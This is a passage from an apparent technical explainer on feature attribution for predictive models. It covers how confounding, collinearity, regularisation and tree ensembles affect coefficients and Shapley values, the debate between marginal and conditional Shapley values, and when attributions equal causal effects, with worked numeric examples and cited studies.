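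Westfall and Yarkoni illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools over 120 summer days. Hot weather increases both, and their correlation is 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduces it to −0.02, but adjusting instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.4, reduces it only to 0.33. A spurious relationship remained after this second adjustment in 92 per cent of 10,000 repetitions. Larger samples increase the risk of a false positive because they make a significance test more likely to detect the leftover bias. With 30,000 people, modest correlations of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.8, the false positive rate is 25 per cent instead of the intended 5 per cent.

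They also reported that false positives are most common at moderate reliability, which seemed to imply that a mediocre measurement of a confounder could be worse than a useless one. Zoh and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that the feature of interest and the confounder are measured equally reliably. When both are very noisy, no test detects anything, so there are few false positives. When the feature is measured well, the spurious association shrinks steadily as the confounder's measurement improves, as it does in the table. A poor questionnaire is therefore still better than none here, as long as nobody assumes that including it in the model has removed the confounding.

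### Duplicated columns

Large data sets often record the same thing more than once. *Explainable Machine Learning for Multicomponent Concrete*, a 2025 paper on predicting the properties of concrete, gives the example of a curing age recorded in both days and hours. Suppose the developer's data contain Z and an exact copy. Their coefficients must add up to 2, and any split gives the same predictions. For our person, the attributions of the two columns might be 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 5 and −3. Least squares has no unique solution here, so the split the developer gets depends on the software.

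Developers often fit linear models with a penalty on large coefficients, and the type of penalty affects how the coefficients are split between identical columns. *Ridge regression* penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, which favours an equal split because 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0². The *lasso* penalises the sum of the absolute values, which is 2 for every split without a negative coefficient, so it favours none of them. Zou and Hastie (2005) prove both results for any pair of identical columns in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*. When features are very similar but not identical, they write, the lasso tends to keep one of them and "does not care which one is selected". Their elastic net combines the two penalties. Breheny's lecture notes at the University of Iowa give an example with two observations and two identical columns, where the lasso has infinitely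 many solutions on a line and the elastic net gives both columns the same coefficient.

The equal split requires features on the same scale, and Zou and Hastie standardise theirs first. Without that step, ridge regression would rely more on a duration in hours than on the same duration in days, because the values in hours are 24 times as large and need a smaller coefficient to produce the same effect. The hours column would receive 24² = 576 times the attribution of the days column.

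An exact copy of Z affects only how Z's credit is divided. The treatment keeps its coefficient of 1 and the tea its coefficient of 0, apart from any distortion by the penalty. Redundancy that involves the treatment is more harmful. Suppose the developer from the previous section, who had a complete record of U₁ (the other influences on how much treatment people take), now adds Z as well. No two columns are copies, but X₁ = Z + U₁ holds exactly, so adding any number a to the treatment's coefficient and subtracting it from the coefficients of Z and U₁ leaves every prediction unchanged. The true effects of 1, 2 and 0 fit the data perfectly, but so do 3, 0 and −2, and no amount of data can distinguish them. A very light ridge penalty would give 4/3, 5/3 and −1/3, while a very light lasso penalty happens to give the true effects.

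A ridge penalty also partly undoes the adjustment for Z, even when no feature is redundant. It favours many small coefficients over one large one, so it shifts some of the weight on Z to the tea. Adding 0.1 times the sum of the squared coefficients to the average squared error changes the treatment's coefficient from 1 to 1.06, the tea's from 0 to 0.15 and Z's from 2 to 1.63. The tea gets credit again even though the model includes an exact measurement of the confounder.

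### Estimates that vary between samples

So far the developer has had unlimited data. In a finite sample the estimated coefficients vary by chance, and correlation among the features makes them vary more. If the noise in the outcome has variance σ² and the sample contains n people, the variance of an estimated coefficient is approximately

σ² / (n × variance of feature j) × 1 / (1 − Rⱼ²)

Here Rⱼ² is the proportion of feature j's variance that the other features can predict linearly. The last factor, the *variance inflation factor*, is 1 when the other features predict none of that variance and grows without limit as they come closer to predicting all of it. It grows because least squares estimates a feature's coefficient only from the variation that the other features can't predict.

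In the running example, the treatment and the tea predict two-thirds of the variance of Z, so Z has an inflation factor of 3. The treatment and the tea each have a factor of 2. With 100 people and a noise variance of 1, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 0.10 for the treatment's coefficient and 0.17 for Z's. Our person's attribution for the treatment would be about 2 ± 0.2. Without Z, the treatment's inflation factor was lower, at 1.33, but its standard error was higher, at 0.12, because Z's effect on health counted as noise. Adding a strong confounder can make a coefficient more precise as well as less biased.

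Adding a second, nearly perfect measurement of Z makes the coefficients unstable. If it differs from Z by independent noise with a variance of only 0.01, the variance inflation factors of the two columns are about 100, and the standard error of each coefficient is about 1. The true coefficients are 2 for Z and 0 for the near-copy, but in roughly one sample out of six the near-copy gets the larger estimate. One sample might give 2.5 and −0.5, and the next 0.8 and 1.2. The sum of the two has a standard error of only 0.17, so the data determine the pair's total credit much more precisely than how that credit is divided. Reporting one combined attribution for both columns avoids the problem.

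Chen and colleagues suggest ridge regression for such cases. *Linear regression reporting practices for health researchers, a cross-sectional meta-research study* gives 10 as the usual warning level for the inflation factor and notes that some statisticians worry from 3 upwards. It lists dropping the variable with the highest factor as a possible treatment, although clinical understanding is its preferred guide. In the running example, Z has the highest factor of the three features, right at the stricter limit, but dropping it would bring back all of the confounding bias. A high inflation factor for a confounder means that it is closely linked to the other features, and leaving it out is dangerous for the same reason.

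### Tree ensembles and the choice of model

For tabular data, many developers use ensembles of decision trees instead of linear predictors. A decision tree splits the data repeatedly, using one feature each time, so every split requires a choice between redundant features. According to the documentation of XGBoost, a popular program for such models, the effect of two perfectly correlated features depends on how the ensemble is trained. A *random forest* trains its trees independently, so about half of them use each feature and the importance divides about equally. *Gradient boosting* trains each tree on the errors left by the earlier trees. Once one feature has been used, the other can do little to reduce the remaining error, so in theory all the importance goes to whichever was used first. Random forests therefore treat copies of a feature somewhat as ridge regression does, and gradient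 boosting treats them somewhat as the lasso does.

In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) retrained models many times and compared the resulting lists of feature importances. They measured stability as the average rank correlation between the lists, where 1 means the same order every time. On simulated data with groups of correlated features, one very large boosted model was the least stable method at every level of correlation, though its score never fell below 0.92. The differences were much larger on a data set of breast tumours with 30 features, many of them near-duplicates such as radius, perimeter and area. There, the usual workflow of explaining the best of 30 tuned boosted models had a stability of 0.376, compared with 0.922 for a random forest. Averaging the attributions of boosted models trained with different random seeds raised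 stability to 0.862, and a more elaborate averaging procedure raised it to 0.925.

A companion paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), gives a simple reason why no ranking of a single model's features can avoid this. If feature A gets more credit than B in one trained model but less in an equally good one, a fixed ranking without ties must contradict one of the two models. In the tumour data, the largest perimeter and the largest area have a correlation of 0.98, and their order differed in 48 per cent of comparisons between retrained models. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but swapped places in only 2 per cent of comparisons, because one is clearly more important than the other. Using different test data each time caused part of the measured instability. With a fixed test set, the proportion of unstable pairs fell from 37 to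 23 per cent.

The paper also derives how unequally boosting should divide splits among a group of correlated features. At a correlation of 0.9, the basic formula predicts that the leading feature gets 5.3 times as many splits as each of the others. The measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth, so the formula greatly overestimates the effect for realistic models.

Averaging over retrained models removes the arbitrary part of how credit is divided, but it does not remove confounding. If Z is missing from the data, every retrained model overstates the treatment's effect, and so does the average. Methods that give each tree a random subset of the features can create confounding even when Z is in the data. A tree in a random forest that cannot use Z will split on the tea as a substitute. Because the trees are trained independently, no later tree corrects this, and the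 tea keeps some credit.

The type of model also affects how features are ranked. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2024) trained four kinds of model to identify which of 1,500 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, had had a heart attack. All four used the same ten features and were about equally accurate, but many of the features ranked differently from model to model. Body mass index, for example, came last in a decision tree and in logistic regression, seventh in a support vector machine and third in a boosted model. The positions of alcohol consumption and waist-hip ratio varied similarly. Their second example used 22 features to predict whether 500 airline passengers were satisfied. Travel class came first in two of the models, online boarding in another and in-flight wifi in the fourth.

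Salih and colleagues blame both the choice of model and collinearity, but the comparison cannot separate the two. The four models can learn different shapes of relationship, and the heart study's test set has 300 people, so the order of weak features may partly reflect chance. The paper's explanation of the low scores does fit the arithmetic above. A feature can correlate with the outcome and still score low because other features have already accounted for its information. The tea scores low for this reason once Z is in the model, which matches its lack of any effect. A Z that works only through the treatment scores low for the same reason, even though it has a real effect. Body mass index is an example of this second case if it raises the risk of a heart attack mainly through cholesterol and blood pressure, and those are in the model.

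As a remedy, Salih and colleagues propose removing the top feature, retraining the model, and repeating this to see how the other features move. They build a new ranking from these movements. In the airline data, it lifted ease of online booking from fifteenth place to fifth. In the running example, the first step would remove Z, and the tea's mean absolute attribution would jump from 0 to 0.75. The jump is a correct sign that the tea and Z share information, but moving the tea up the ranking because of it would restore the credit that adding the confounder had removed.

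## Shapley values that share credit between correlated variables

With health consciousness in the model, the tea's marginal Shapley value fell to zero, but its conditional Shapley value for the same model and person is 1.11 out of a total of 4. The conditional rule gives a feature credit for the information it provides about the other features, as well as for its own place in the formula.

### Two correlated features

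Take a linear predictor f(x) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ whose features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. Once we know that feature 1 has the value x₁, the expected value of feature 2 is r·x₁, and the same holds with the features swapped. The four values of v are

v(none) = b₀

v(1) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂·r·x₁

v(2) = b₀ + b₂x₂ + b₁·r·x₂

v(1, 2) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

If feature 1 comes first, its gain is b₁x₁ + r·b₂x₁. The second part arises because x₁ shifts the expected value of feature 2 from 0 to r·x₁. If feature 1 comes second, x₂ has already shifted the expected value of feature 1 to r·x₂, so the gain is only b₁x₁ − r·b₁x₂. The average of the two gains is

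φ₁ = b₁x₁ + (r/2)(b₂x₁ − b₁x₂)

The first term is the marginal Shapley value. The second is a transfer between the features, which has the opposite sign in the formula for φ₂. The transfer is zero when the features are uncorrelated. At a correlation of 1 the features are duplicate columns with the same value, and the conditional rule gives each half of (b₁ + b₂)x₁, regardless of the arbitrary way training split the coefficients between them.

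Rozenfeld, who gives the same formula, points to the case b₁ = 0. The model then ignores feature 1, but its attribution is (r/2)b₂x₁.

In the running example without Z, the correlation between treatment and tea is 1/2, and their marginal values are 10/3 and 4/3. Our person has the same value for both features, so the transfer is (1/4)(4/3 − 10/3) = −1/2. This moves half a point from the treatment to the tea, giving conditional values of 2.83 and 1.83.

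### All eight sets in the running example

With Z in the model, the predictor is x₁ + 2z. To find v for any set of known features, we need only the expected values of treatment and health consciousness given those features.

| Known features | Expected treatment | Expected Z | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| X₂ | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| X₁, X₂ | 2 | 4/3 | 14/3 |
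| X₁, Z | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| X₂, Z | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| X₁, X₂, Z | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The tea adds 3 if it comes first, 2/3 if it comes after the treatment alone, and nothing once Z is known. The first two cases have weights 1/3 and 1/6, so the tea's Shapley value is 1 + 1/9 = 1.11. The treatment adds 4 when it comes first, 5/3 after the tea alone, 1 after Z alone, and 1 after both, which gives it a value of 2.11. Z adds 3 when it comes first, nothing after either other feature alone, and −2/3 after both, which gives it a value of 0.78.

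The tea, which has a coefficient of zero and no effect on health, receives more credit than health consciousness, which has the largest effect of the three. This is partly specific to this person, whose treatment and tea suggest a higher health consciousness than the true one, so learning z last lowers the prediction. Over the whole population, the mean absolute attributions are 1.40 for Z, 1.32 for the treatment and 0.66 for the tea. This order is more sensible, but the tea still receives half as much credit as the effective treatment.

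Measuring the confounder removed all of the tea's marginal credit, but it only lowers the conditional credit from 1.83 to 1.11. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) prove in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that if a model predicts as well as its features allow, the conditional v(S) equals the expected outcome given the features in S. That expectation is a property of the population and does not depend on what else the model contains, so the four sets without Z have the values 0, 4, 3 and 14/3 in both models. Adding Z lowers the tea's conditional credit because it brings in four new sets in which the tea gains nothing, but it leaves the tea's old gains in place.

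Frye and colleagues checked the result on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest to predict whether a person had taken LSD, using the person's use of ten other drugs as features, and trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of these features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a drug as a feature agreed with its conditional Shapley value in the full model. Conditional values thus measure how well a feature predicts the outcome, so a proxy for a confounder gets a high value because it predicts the outcome well.

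### Closed forms and estimates

Two papers from 2026 give exact formulas for linear predictors with normally distributed features. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, cover three features, one of which correlates equally with the other two. The running example has this structure, and their formula reproduces the values above. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, cover any number of features. For each feature they form a matrix from the covariances alone, and the attribution is the coefficients times this matrix times the person's deviations from the means. In the running example this gives

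treatment: 1.44x₁ − 0.14x₂ − 0.50z

tea: −0.06x₁ + 0.61x₂

health consciousness: −0.39x₁ − 0.47x₂ + 2.50z

The attribution to each feature can depend on the values of all the features. For someone with average treatment and tea but z = 1, the treatment's attribution is −0.50, because a person that health-conscious would normally take more of it. By contrast, the marginal Shapley value of an average treatment is always zero.

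The matrix involves every subset of the features, so the computation roughly doubles with each additional feature. However, the same matrix applies to every person, so it only needs to be computed once, as Chen and colleagues had already found in 2020.

With real data, the larger difficulty is the conditional distribution. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that analysts typically do not know it and must approximate it. The obvious way to estimate v is to average the predictions for people in the data who share the known values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that this can fail. If each of a person's values is unique in the data, the only match is that person, so v equals the full prediction as soon as one feature is known. All features then receive equal credit, whatever the model does.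 Each of our person's three features would get 4/3.

### The dummy axiom

Sundararajan and Najmi also propose a *dummy axiom*, which requires an attribution of zero for any feature that never changes the model's output. Conditional values violate this axiom. They still have the Shapley value's zero-share property, which game theorists call by the same name but which concerns v rather than the model's output.

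Janzing and colleagues give a minimal example in which two features are always equal, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model outputs the first. When both features are 1, the prediction exceeds the average by 1/2, and the conditional rule gives each feature 1/4, even though the model ignores the second. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same behaviour in a lasso model of disease progression in 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of ten features, but the other seven also received credit under the conditional rule.

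In 2020 Chen and colleagues recast these complaints as a choice between attributions that are "true to the model" and attributions that are "true to the data", and later papers adopted these terms. Their first experiment used 25,535 participants in NHANES, a United States health survey. A linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not from body-mass index. Marginal values gave body-mass index no credit. Conditional values gave it credit because it correlates with the features in the model, and they gave those features less. A conditional explanation of the same model therefore also depends on which variables the analyst includes in the explanation.

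### The case for being true to the model

Chen and colleagues used data from LendingClub, an online lending company, to simulate a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what produced the rejection. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features twice, by marginal and by conditional Shapley values. They then set the top features in each ranking to their averages, one after another, up to ten of them. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

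The direction of this result follows from the formula. On the log-odds scale, setting a feature to its mean changes the output by minus its marginal value, so no ranking can lower the output faster than one by marginal values. In the running example with Z, the conditional ranking is treatment, tea, Z. Setting these to zero in turn takes the prediction from 4 to 2, leaves it at 2, then takes it to 0. A ranking by marginal values avoids the second step, which changes nothing. The experiment shows that the gap is large in real loan data. It does not show that applicants who changed their circumstances would default less often, because it changed only the recorded inputs.

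Janzing and colleagues, Sundararajan and Najmi, and Rozenfeld all prefer attributions that describe the model. Rozenfeld's argument goes beyond the dummy axiom. With two features, a feature's conditional value is the average of the credit it would receive under two causal stories. In the model without Z, if the treatment made people drink tea, the treatment would receive 4 and the tea 0.67. If the tea made people take the treatment, the treatment would receive 1.67 and the tea 3. The averages, 2.83 for the treatment and 1.83 for the tea, are the conditional values, although neither story is true. Rozenfeld concludes that using the conditional rule confuses correlation with causation. This argument rules out reading conditional values as causal contributions, but it doesn't refute Frye and colleagues, who defend them as a measure of information.

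### The case for being true to the data

Different formulas can give the same prediction for every possible person, as x₁ + 2z and 3x₁ − 2u₁ do when the data include the treatment, Z and U₁ (the other influences on treatment). For our person, the marginal values of the treatment, Z and U₁ are 2, 2 and 0 under the first formula and 6, 0 and −2 under the second. The conditional values are 2, 1.5 and 0.5 under both. Someone who wants to learn about the data, and sees the formula as an accident of training, has reason to prefer the conditional values because they don't depend on which of these formulas the model uses.

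A developer can exploit this freedom to hide how a model's predictions relate to a sensitive variable. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The second network made the same prediction as the first for 98.5 per cent of the data, but the marginal value of sex dropped to zero. The conditional values were similar for both networks.

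Conditional values can also credit a cause that works through another feature. Van de Wiel and colleagues simulated a gene that affects a patient's outcome partly by worsening the disease state. The model explained 88 per cent of the variance. Marginal values assigned 66 percentage points of this to the disease state and 11 to the gene, while conditional values assigned them 50 and 25.

However, the conditional rule does not distinguish such a cause from a variable with no effect. In the variant of the running example where health consciousness works only through the treatment, the predictor is x₁ and our person's prediction is 2. The conditional values are 1.33 for the treatment, 0.33 for Z and 0.33 for the tea. Z and the tea receive the same credit, even though only Z affects health in this variant.

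Sarpong and Commey consider the marginal rule suited to debugging and the conditional rule suited to measuring predictive importance in the observed population. Chen and colleagues divide the uses in much the same way. This division is the most defensible one, provided that readers are told which rule produced an attribution. There is still no agreed practice, however. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes the conditional version as standard, while Rozenfeld advises against using it at all when features are correlated.

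### Detecting reliance on an excluded variable

The dummy axiom is awkward for anyone investigating discrimination. If a lender removes ethnicity from its model but keeps postcodes, a method that satisfies the axiom will always give ethnicity zero credit. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, therefore consider it essential to credit unused variables in this setting, though they acknowledge that others disapprove.

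They studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Race is not one of its inputs, and the company keeps the algorithm secret. Their method needs only COMPAS's predictions. It defines v(S) as the average prediction among people who match the defendant on the variables in S, so its attributions are very nearly conditional Shapley values. They applied it to 5,278 Black and White defendants in Broward County, Florida, coding a prediction of reoffending as 1 and a prediction of not reoffending as 0. The attribution for race was positive for every Black defendant, averaging 0.067, and negative for every White defendant, averaging −0.101.

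These figures show that race carries information about the predictions beyond what age, sex, prior convictions and the type of charge account for in the Shapley average. They do not show how the association arose. In the running example, suppose the developer trains the model without Z, and an auditor later measures Z and includes it in the explanation. Z's conditional value for our person is 0.78. The coefficients did absorb part of Z's effect, so the audit has detected real confounding in the model. But if the developer had used the true effects, so that the predictor was x₁ alone, Z would still receive 0.33, only because health-conscious people take more of the treatment.

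Conditional values can also cause false alarms. An auditor checking whether the model with Z depends on tea would find that tea has an attribution of 1.11, even though it has no influence on the model's output. Sundararajan and Najmi warn of this mistake in a fairness analysis. A conditional value above zero is a reason to investigate. Chen and colleagues note that simpler tools, such as checking which features correlate with the sensitive one, can also find the proxies.

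### Inputs that could not exist

The main objection to marginal values is that computing them involves running the model on people who could not exist, such as the twelve-year-olds with driving licences. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, mention patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic pressure, people who finished school before they were born, and residents of both Idaho and Los Angeles County. No training data constrain a model's output for such inputs. Mase and colleagues conclude that users cannot trust an explanation based on them, and they cite an attack in which an algorithm treats real people unfairly but the artificial ones fairly, so the explanation looks fair.

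Frye and colleagues tested marginal and conditional Shapley values in a simulation where they knew the right answer. Each case had 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value that was either 0 or 1. In the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A detector identified the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should give those five features the most credit. Marginal values failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when there was almost no noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often. Marginal values went wrong because they mix features from different cases, which creates new outliers that the detector responds to.

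Defenders of marginal values reply that unrealistic inputs are needed to separate correlated features. As Chen and colleagues point out in their 2022 survey of algorithms, the only way to find out that a model depends on body-mass index and not on weight is to change one while holding the other fixed. Rozenfeld adds that bad extrapolation is a practical problem that developers can at least partly fix, whereas the conditional rule is flawed in principle. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest rating for clarity to a variant that draws every unknown feature independently, even though it produces more impossible inputs than the marginal rule does.

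The objection to running a model on impossible cases has little force for linear predictors. One more unit of treatment raises a linear model's output by the same amount in every case, so the marginal value does not depend on whether the filled-in cases could occur. But the detector in the simulation by Frye and colleagues was a tree-based model, whose output depends on the combination of features. The objection is stronger the more a model relies on such combinations.

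### Finding genes, with and without confounding

The best experimental evidence for conditional values comes from a test of how well they identify causal genes. Chen and colleagues started with measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They chose 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 measurements plus independent noise. They fitted a lasso model and ranked the genes twice, once by the average size of their conditional Shapley values and once by that of their marginal values. The conditional ranking contained more of the 40 causal genes at every position in the list than the marginal one, and both did better than a random order.

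The two-feature formula suggests why. If the lasso drops a causal gene and keeps a correlated neighbour, the causal gene has a marginal value of zero and ties with hundreds of irrelevant genes. Its conditional value is (r/2)b₂x₁, so it ranks above them.

An elastic net has a similar effect during training because it spreads the coefficients over correlated genes. Its marginal Shapley values recovered more causal genes than the lasso's marginal values, and performed about as well as the lasso's conditional values. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the matrices for the conditional values took six hours on a 2018 laptop.

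The simulated response had no hidden confounder, so every association between a gene and the response began with a causal gene. When credit spread outwards from a strong predictor, there was a causal gene nearby. In real patients, a hidden variable, such as the proportion of a certain cell type in the sample, might influence both the response and many genes.

A small calculation can test whether the advantage would hold. Suppose gene A has an effect of 1 and gene B an effect of 0.25, and both are independent of everything else. Four other genes are almost perfectly positively correlated, and a one-unit rise in all four is associated with a rise of 2 in the response. All the genes have the same variance, and several hundred others are irrelevant. The lasso keeps one of the four correlated genes, with a coefficient of about 2, ignoring shrinkage. For someone one unit above average in every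 gene, the marginal Shapley values are 2 for the kept gene, 1 for A, 0.25 for B and zero for the rest. The conditional values are 1 for A, 0.5 for each of the four correlated genes and 0.25 for B.

These numbers follow from the data and the fitted model, so they are the same whatever makes the four genes vary together. The number of correct discoveries, however, depends on why they do. The table excludes correct discoveries made by chance among genes tied at zero.

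| Truth about the four linked genes | Causal genes in total | Found in the first six places, marginal | Found in the first six places, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four are causes | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| One is a cause, and the lasso kept another | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| None is a cause, and a hidden confounder drives all four | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Under confounding, the conditional ranking loses its advantage. It puts a causal gene first, while the marginal ranking puts a false one first. But it then lists four false genes before B, which the marginal ranking puts third. A laboratory that could test only three genes would find both causes with the marginal ranking and one with the conditional ranking. An elastic net that divided the coefficient equally among the four genes would have marginal values identical to the conditional ones here, so it would have the same weakness.

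Even without confounding, sharing credit is a poor way to pick a minimal set of features. *MinShap* (2026) considers a chain in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and only X₃ influences the outcome directly. Once X₃ is known, X₁ and X₂ add nothing to the prediction, but a Shapley value that averages predictive gains over all sets of features can still be positive for them. This might be welcome in the gene search, since X₁ and X₂ are indirect causes of the outcome. But if the arrows ran from X₃ to X₂ and from X₂ to X₁ instead, X₁ and X₂ would get the same credit despite having no effect on the outcome, because the correlations would be the same.

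## When an attribution equals a causal effect

An attribution of 2 for the treatment can be interpreted as the effect of changing the treatment value entered into the model on its output, or as the effect of changing the treatment itself on the patient's health. The first interpretation is always valid for marginal Shapley values, but the second is valid only under conditions that a single model seldom meets for all its features.

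### Changing a number that the program receives

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal values by distinguishing a patient's true features from the numbers the program receives. In their causal graph, each true feature has an arrow to its own number, and each number has an arrow to the output.

Overwriting the dose entry removes only the arrow from the true dose to that entry. The other entries keep their usual joint distribution, so the marginal rule computes the resulting average output.

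The only causal knowledge the argument requires is that a program's inputs cause its output. It doesn't require knowing how the features influence one another, and it holds even if the outcome causes the features, as when a model infers a disease from its symptoms. This is because the argument concerns only the program. Janzing and colleagues note that the Y in their formula is the output of the system and "not a property of the external world".

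They also compared the two rules on simulated data and on 10,299 smartphone recordings of people's movements. They repeatedly drew four of the recordings' 561 features at random, fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three, and measured how far each kind of Shapley value was from the coefficient times the deviation. The marginal values were closer. This confirms that the software computes what it should, but it doesn't show which rule is right, because the coefficient times the deviation is itself the formula for the marginal value.

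### The conditions for a change in the world

Dividing a feature's marginal attribution by its deviation from the mean gives its coefficient:

φⱼ / (xⱼ − μⱼ) = bⱼ

The attribution per unit therefore equals the causal effect of a one-unit change in the feature whenever the regression coefficient does. Whether the coefficient equals that effect is an old question about regression, and the answer doesn't depend on Shapley values.

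Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, answer it in terms of paths. A path is any sequence of arrows that links two variables, whichever way the arrows point. It is causal if every arrow points from the feature towards the outcome. To estimate a total effect, an analyst must block all the other paths that create an association and leave the causal ones alone. For a linear predictor, this leads to the following conditions:

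- The model includes the feature's confounders, or other variables that block the paths through them.
- The model includes no consequence of the feature and no consequence of the outcome.
- The outcome really is a weighted sum of the features plus noise.
- The sample is large enough, people with the same values of the confounders differ in the feature, and the training method does not distort the coefficients.

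The second condition is slightly stricter than necessary, since Cinelli and colleagues show that some consequences of a feature are harmless to include. It also applies only to total effects. Someone who wants a direct effect has to include the variables that transmit the rest of the effect, and their confounders.

The treatment in the running example meets all four conditions when the model includes health consciousness. Its attribution of 2 matches the causal effect, since our person is 2 units above average and each additional unit of treatment raises health by 1. The ridge penalty in the earlier example violates the fourth condition and changes the coefficient to 1.06.

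Violating the third condition can cause a more serious error. Suppose too much treatment is harmful, so its contribution to health is X₁ − X₁²/4 instead of X₁. In this population the least-squares coefficient is still 1, and our person's attribution is still 2. But raising their treatment from 2 to 3 would lower their health by 0.25.

The exposure must also have a single, well-defined version, an assumption listed in *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem* (D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett, 2023). A dose of medicine can meet this condition, but health consciousness probably does not, because a school course, a doctor's warning and an advertising campaign might all raise it, with different effects on health.

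In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) ask when a change in the prediction, after changing one input from 0 to 1, shows that the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, without requiring the change to equal the size of the effect. They prove that the average change is nonzero if and only if the feature is a direct cause, provided that there are no unobserved variables, no feature is a consequence of the outcome, the model reproduces the conditional probabilities exactly, and every independence in the data comes from the structure of the causal graph. This result is useful because it does not require knowing how the features affect one another. For example, biologists can be sure that gene activity influences the production of a protein without knowing which genes regulate which.

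The result is much weaker when some causes are unobserved. In that case, Cheng and colleagues count a proxy for an unobserved cause as a suitable substitute for it. By that standard, the tea's coefficient of 2/3 in the model without Z is correct. The standard may help an expert check whether a model relies on sensible information, but it doesn't help somebody decide whether to drink tea.

### The Table 2 fallacy

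Readers can misinterpret even a model that includes every relevant variable. In the running example with Z, health consciousness has a coefficient of 2, its direct effect. A reader who mistakes this for the total effect, which is 3, will underestimate what a change in health consciousness would do. To estimate the total effect, the developer would have to fit another model without the treatment.

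Epidemiologists call this mistake the *Table 2 fallacy*, after the second table in a medical paper, which often lists the adjusted coefficients of every variable in the model. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) uses the example of a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. Age and smoking may each affect both the risk of infection and the risk of stroke, and age also affects smoking, so the model includes all three variables. The coefficient of HIV is then a total effect. The coefficient of smoking leaves out any effect that smoking has by making infection more likely, and the coefficient of age leaves out the effects of age through smoking and through HIV. The table presents the three coefficients as if they measured the same kind of effect, and a list of Shapley values for a linear model has the same defect.

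*The Table 2 Fallacy*, a web page from DAGitty, a program for drawing causal graphs, uses a three-variable graph with the same structure as the one linking the treatment, health consciousness and health. It warns that the direct effect can be weaker or stronger than the total effect, or opposite in sign. Usually, at most one coefficient in a model is a total effect, so an analyst who wants several effects needs several models. The running example is a partial exception. Neither the treatment nor the tea influences any other feature, so both their coefficients are total effects.

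A covariate's coefficient may not be an effect of any kind, even when the coefficient of another feature is a valid effect. Suppose income, which nobody recorded, has a direct effect of 1 on health and a covariance of 0.5 with health consciousness (Z), which it influences. Once Z is known, the treatment and the tea carry no further information about income, so their coefficients stay at 1 and 0. The coefficient of Z rises to 2.5, which is between its direct effect of 2 and its total effect of 3. Westreich and Greenland make the same point with an unmeasured cause of smoking and stroke, which biases the smoking coefficient but leaves the HIV coefficient correct.

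Bandoli, Palmsten and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Table 2 Fallacy*, found that the fallacy was still common in epidemiology five years after Westreich and Greenland's paper on it.

### Mediators

Developers who worry about omitted variables may be tempted to add every correlated variable they can find. This can remove a correct effect from the model. Suppose the treatment works entirely by improving circulation, M:

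M = X₁ + noise

Y = M + 2Z + noise

The total effect of the treatment on health is still 1. M is a *mediator*, a variable that transmits the effect of one variable to another. If the developer adds M to the model, least squares finds the equation for Y, with coefficients of 1 for circulation, 2 for health consciousness and 0 for the treatment. If our person has m = 2, the attributions are 2 for circulation, 2 for health consciousness and 0 for the treatment, even though the treatment is the reason for the good circulation.

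This zero correctly describes the program, because overwriting the dose field while leaving the circulation field alone does not change the output. The model also predicts better than before, because M includes chance variation in circulation that the treatment does not determine. But a doctor who concluded from the zero that the treatment does not work would stop an effective treatment. *Null importance* (2026) argues more generally that the meaning of a zero Shapley value depends entirely on the value function. Heskes and colleagues criticize marginal values for neglecting indirect effects and propose computing values from a causal graph instead.

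A variable can remove part of the effect from the treatment's attribution without being a mediator. Suppose the developer has only a noisy reading of circulation, and the reading error has the same variance of 1 as the noise in M. The best guess of M is then halfway between the treatment and the reading, so each gets a coefficient of 0.5. Including the reading halves the treatment's credit, even though the reading has no effect on health.

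The result is worse if the mediator has a hidden cause that also affects the outcome. Let the noise in M be a hereditary trait H with a variance of 1, and let H also improve health directly, with an effect of 1. Nobody has recorded H, but the model can compute it as M − X₁. Substituting this into the equation for health gives

Y = M + 2Z + (M − X₁) + noise = −X₁ + 2M + 2Z + noise

The treatment now has a coefficient of −1 and an attribution of −2 for our person, although it still raises health by 1 per unit. H does not confound the treatment, and the coefficient would be correct without M in the model.

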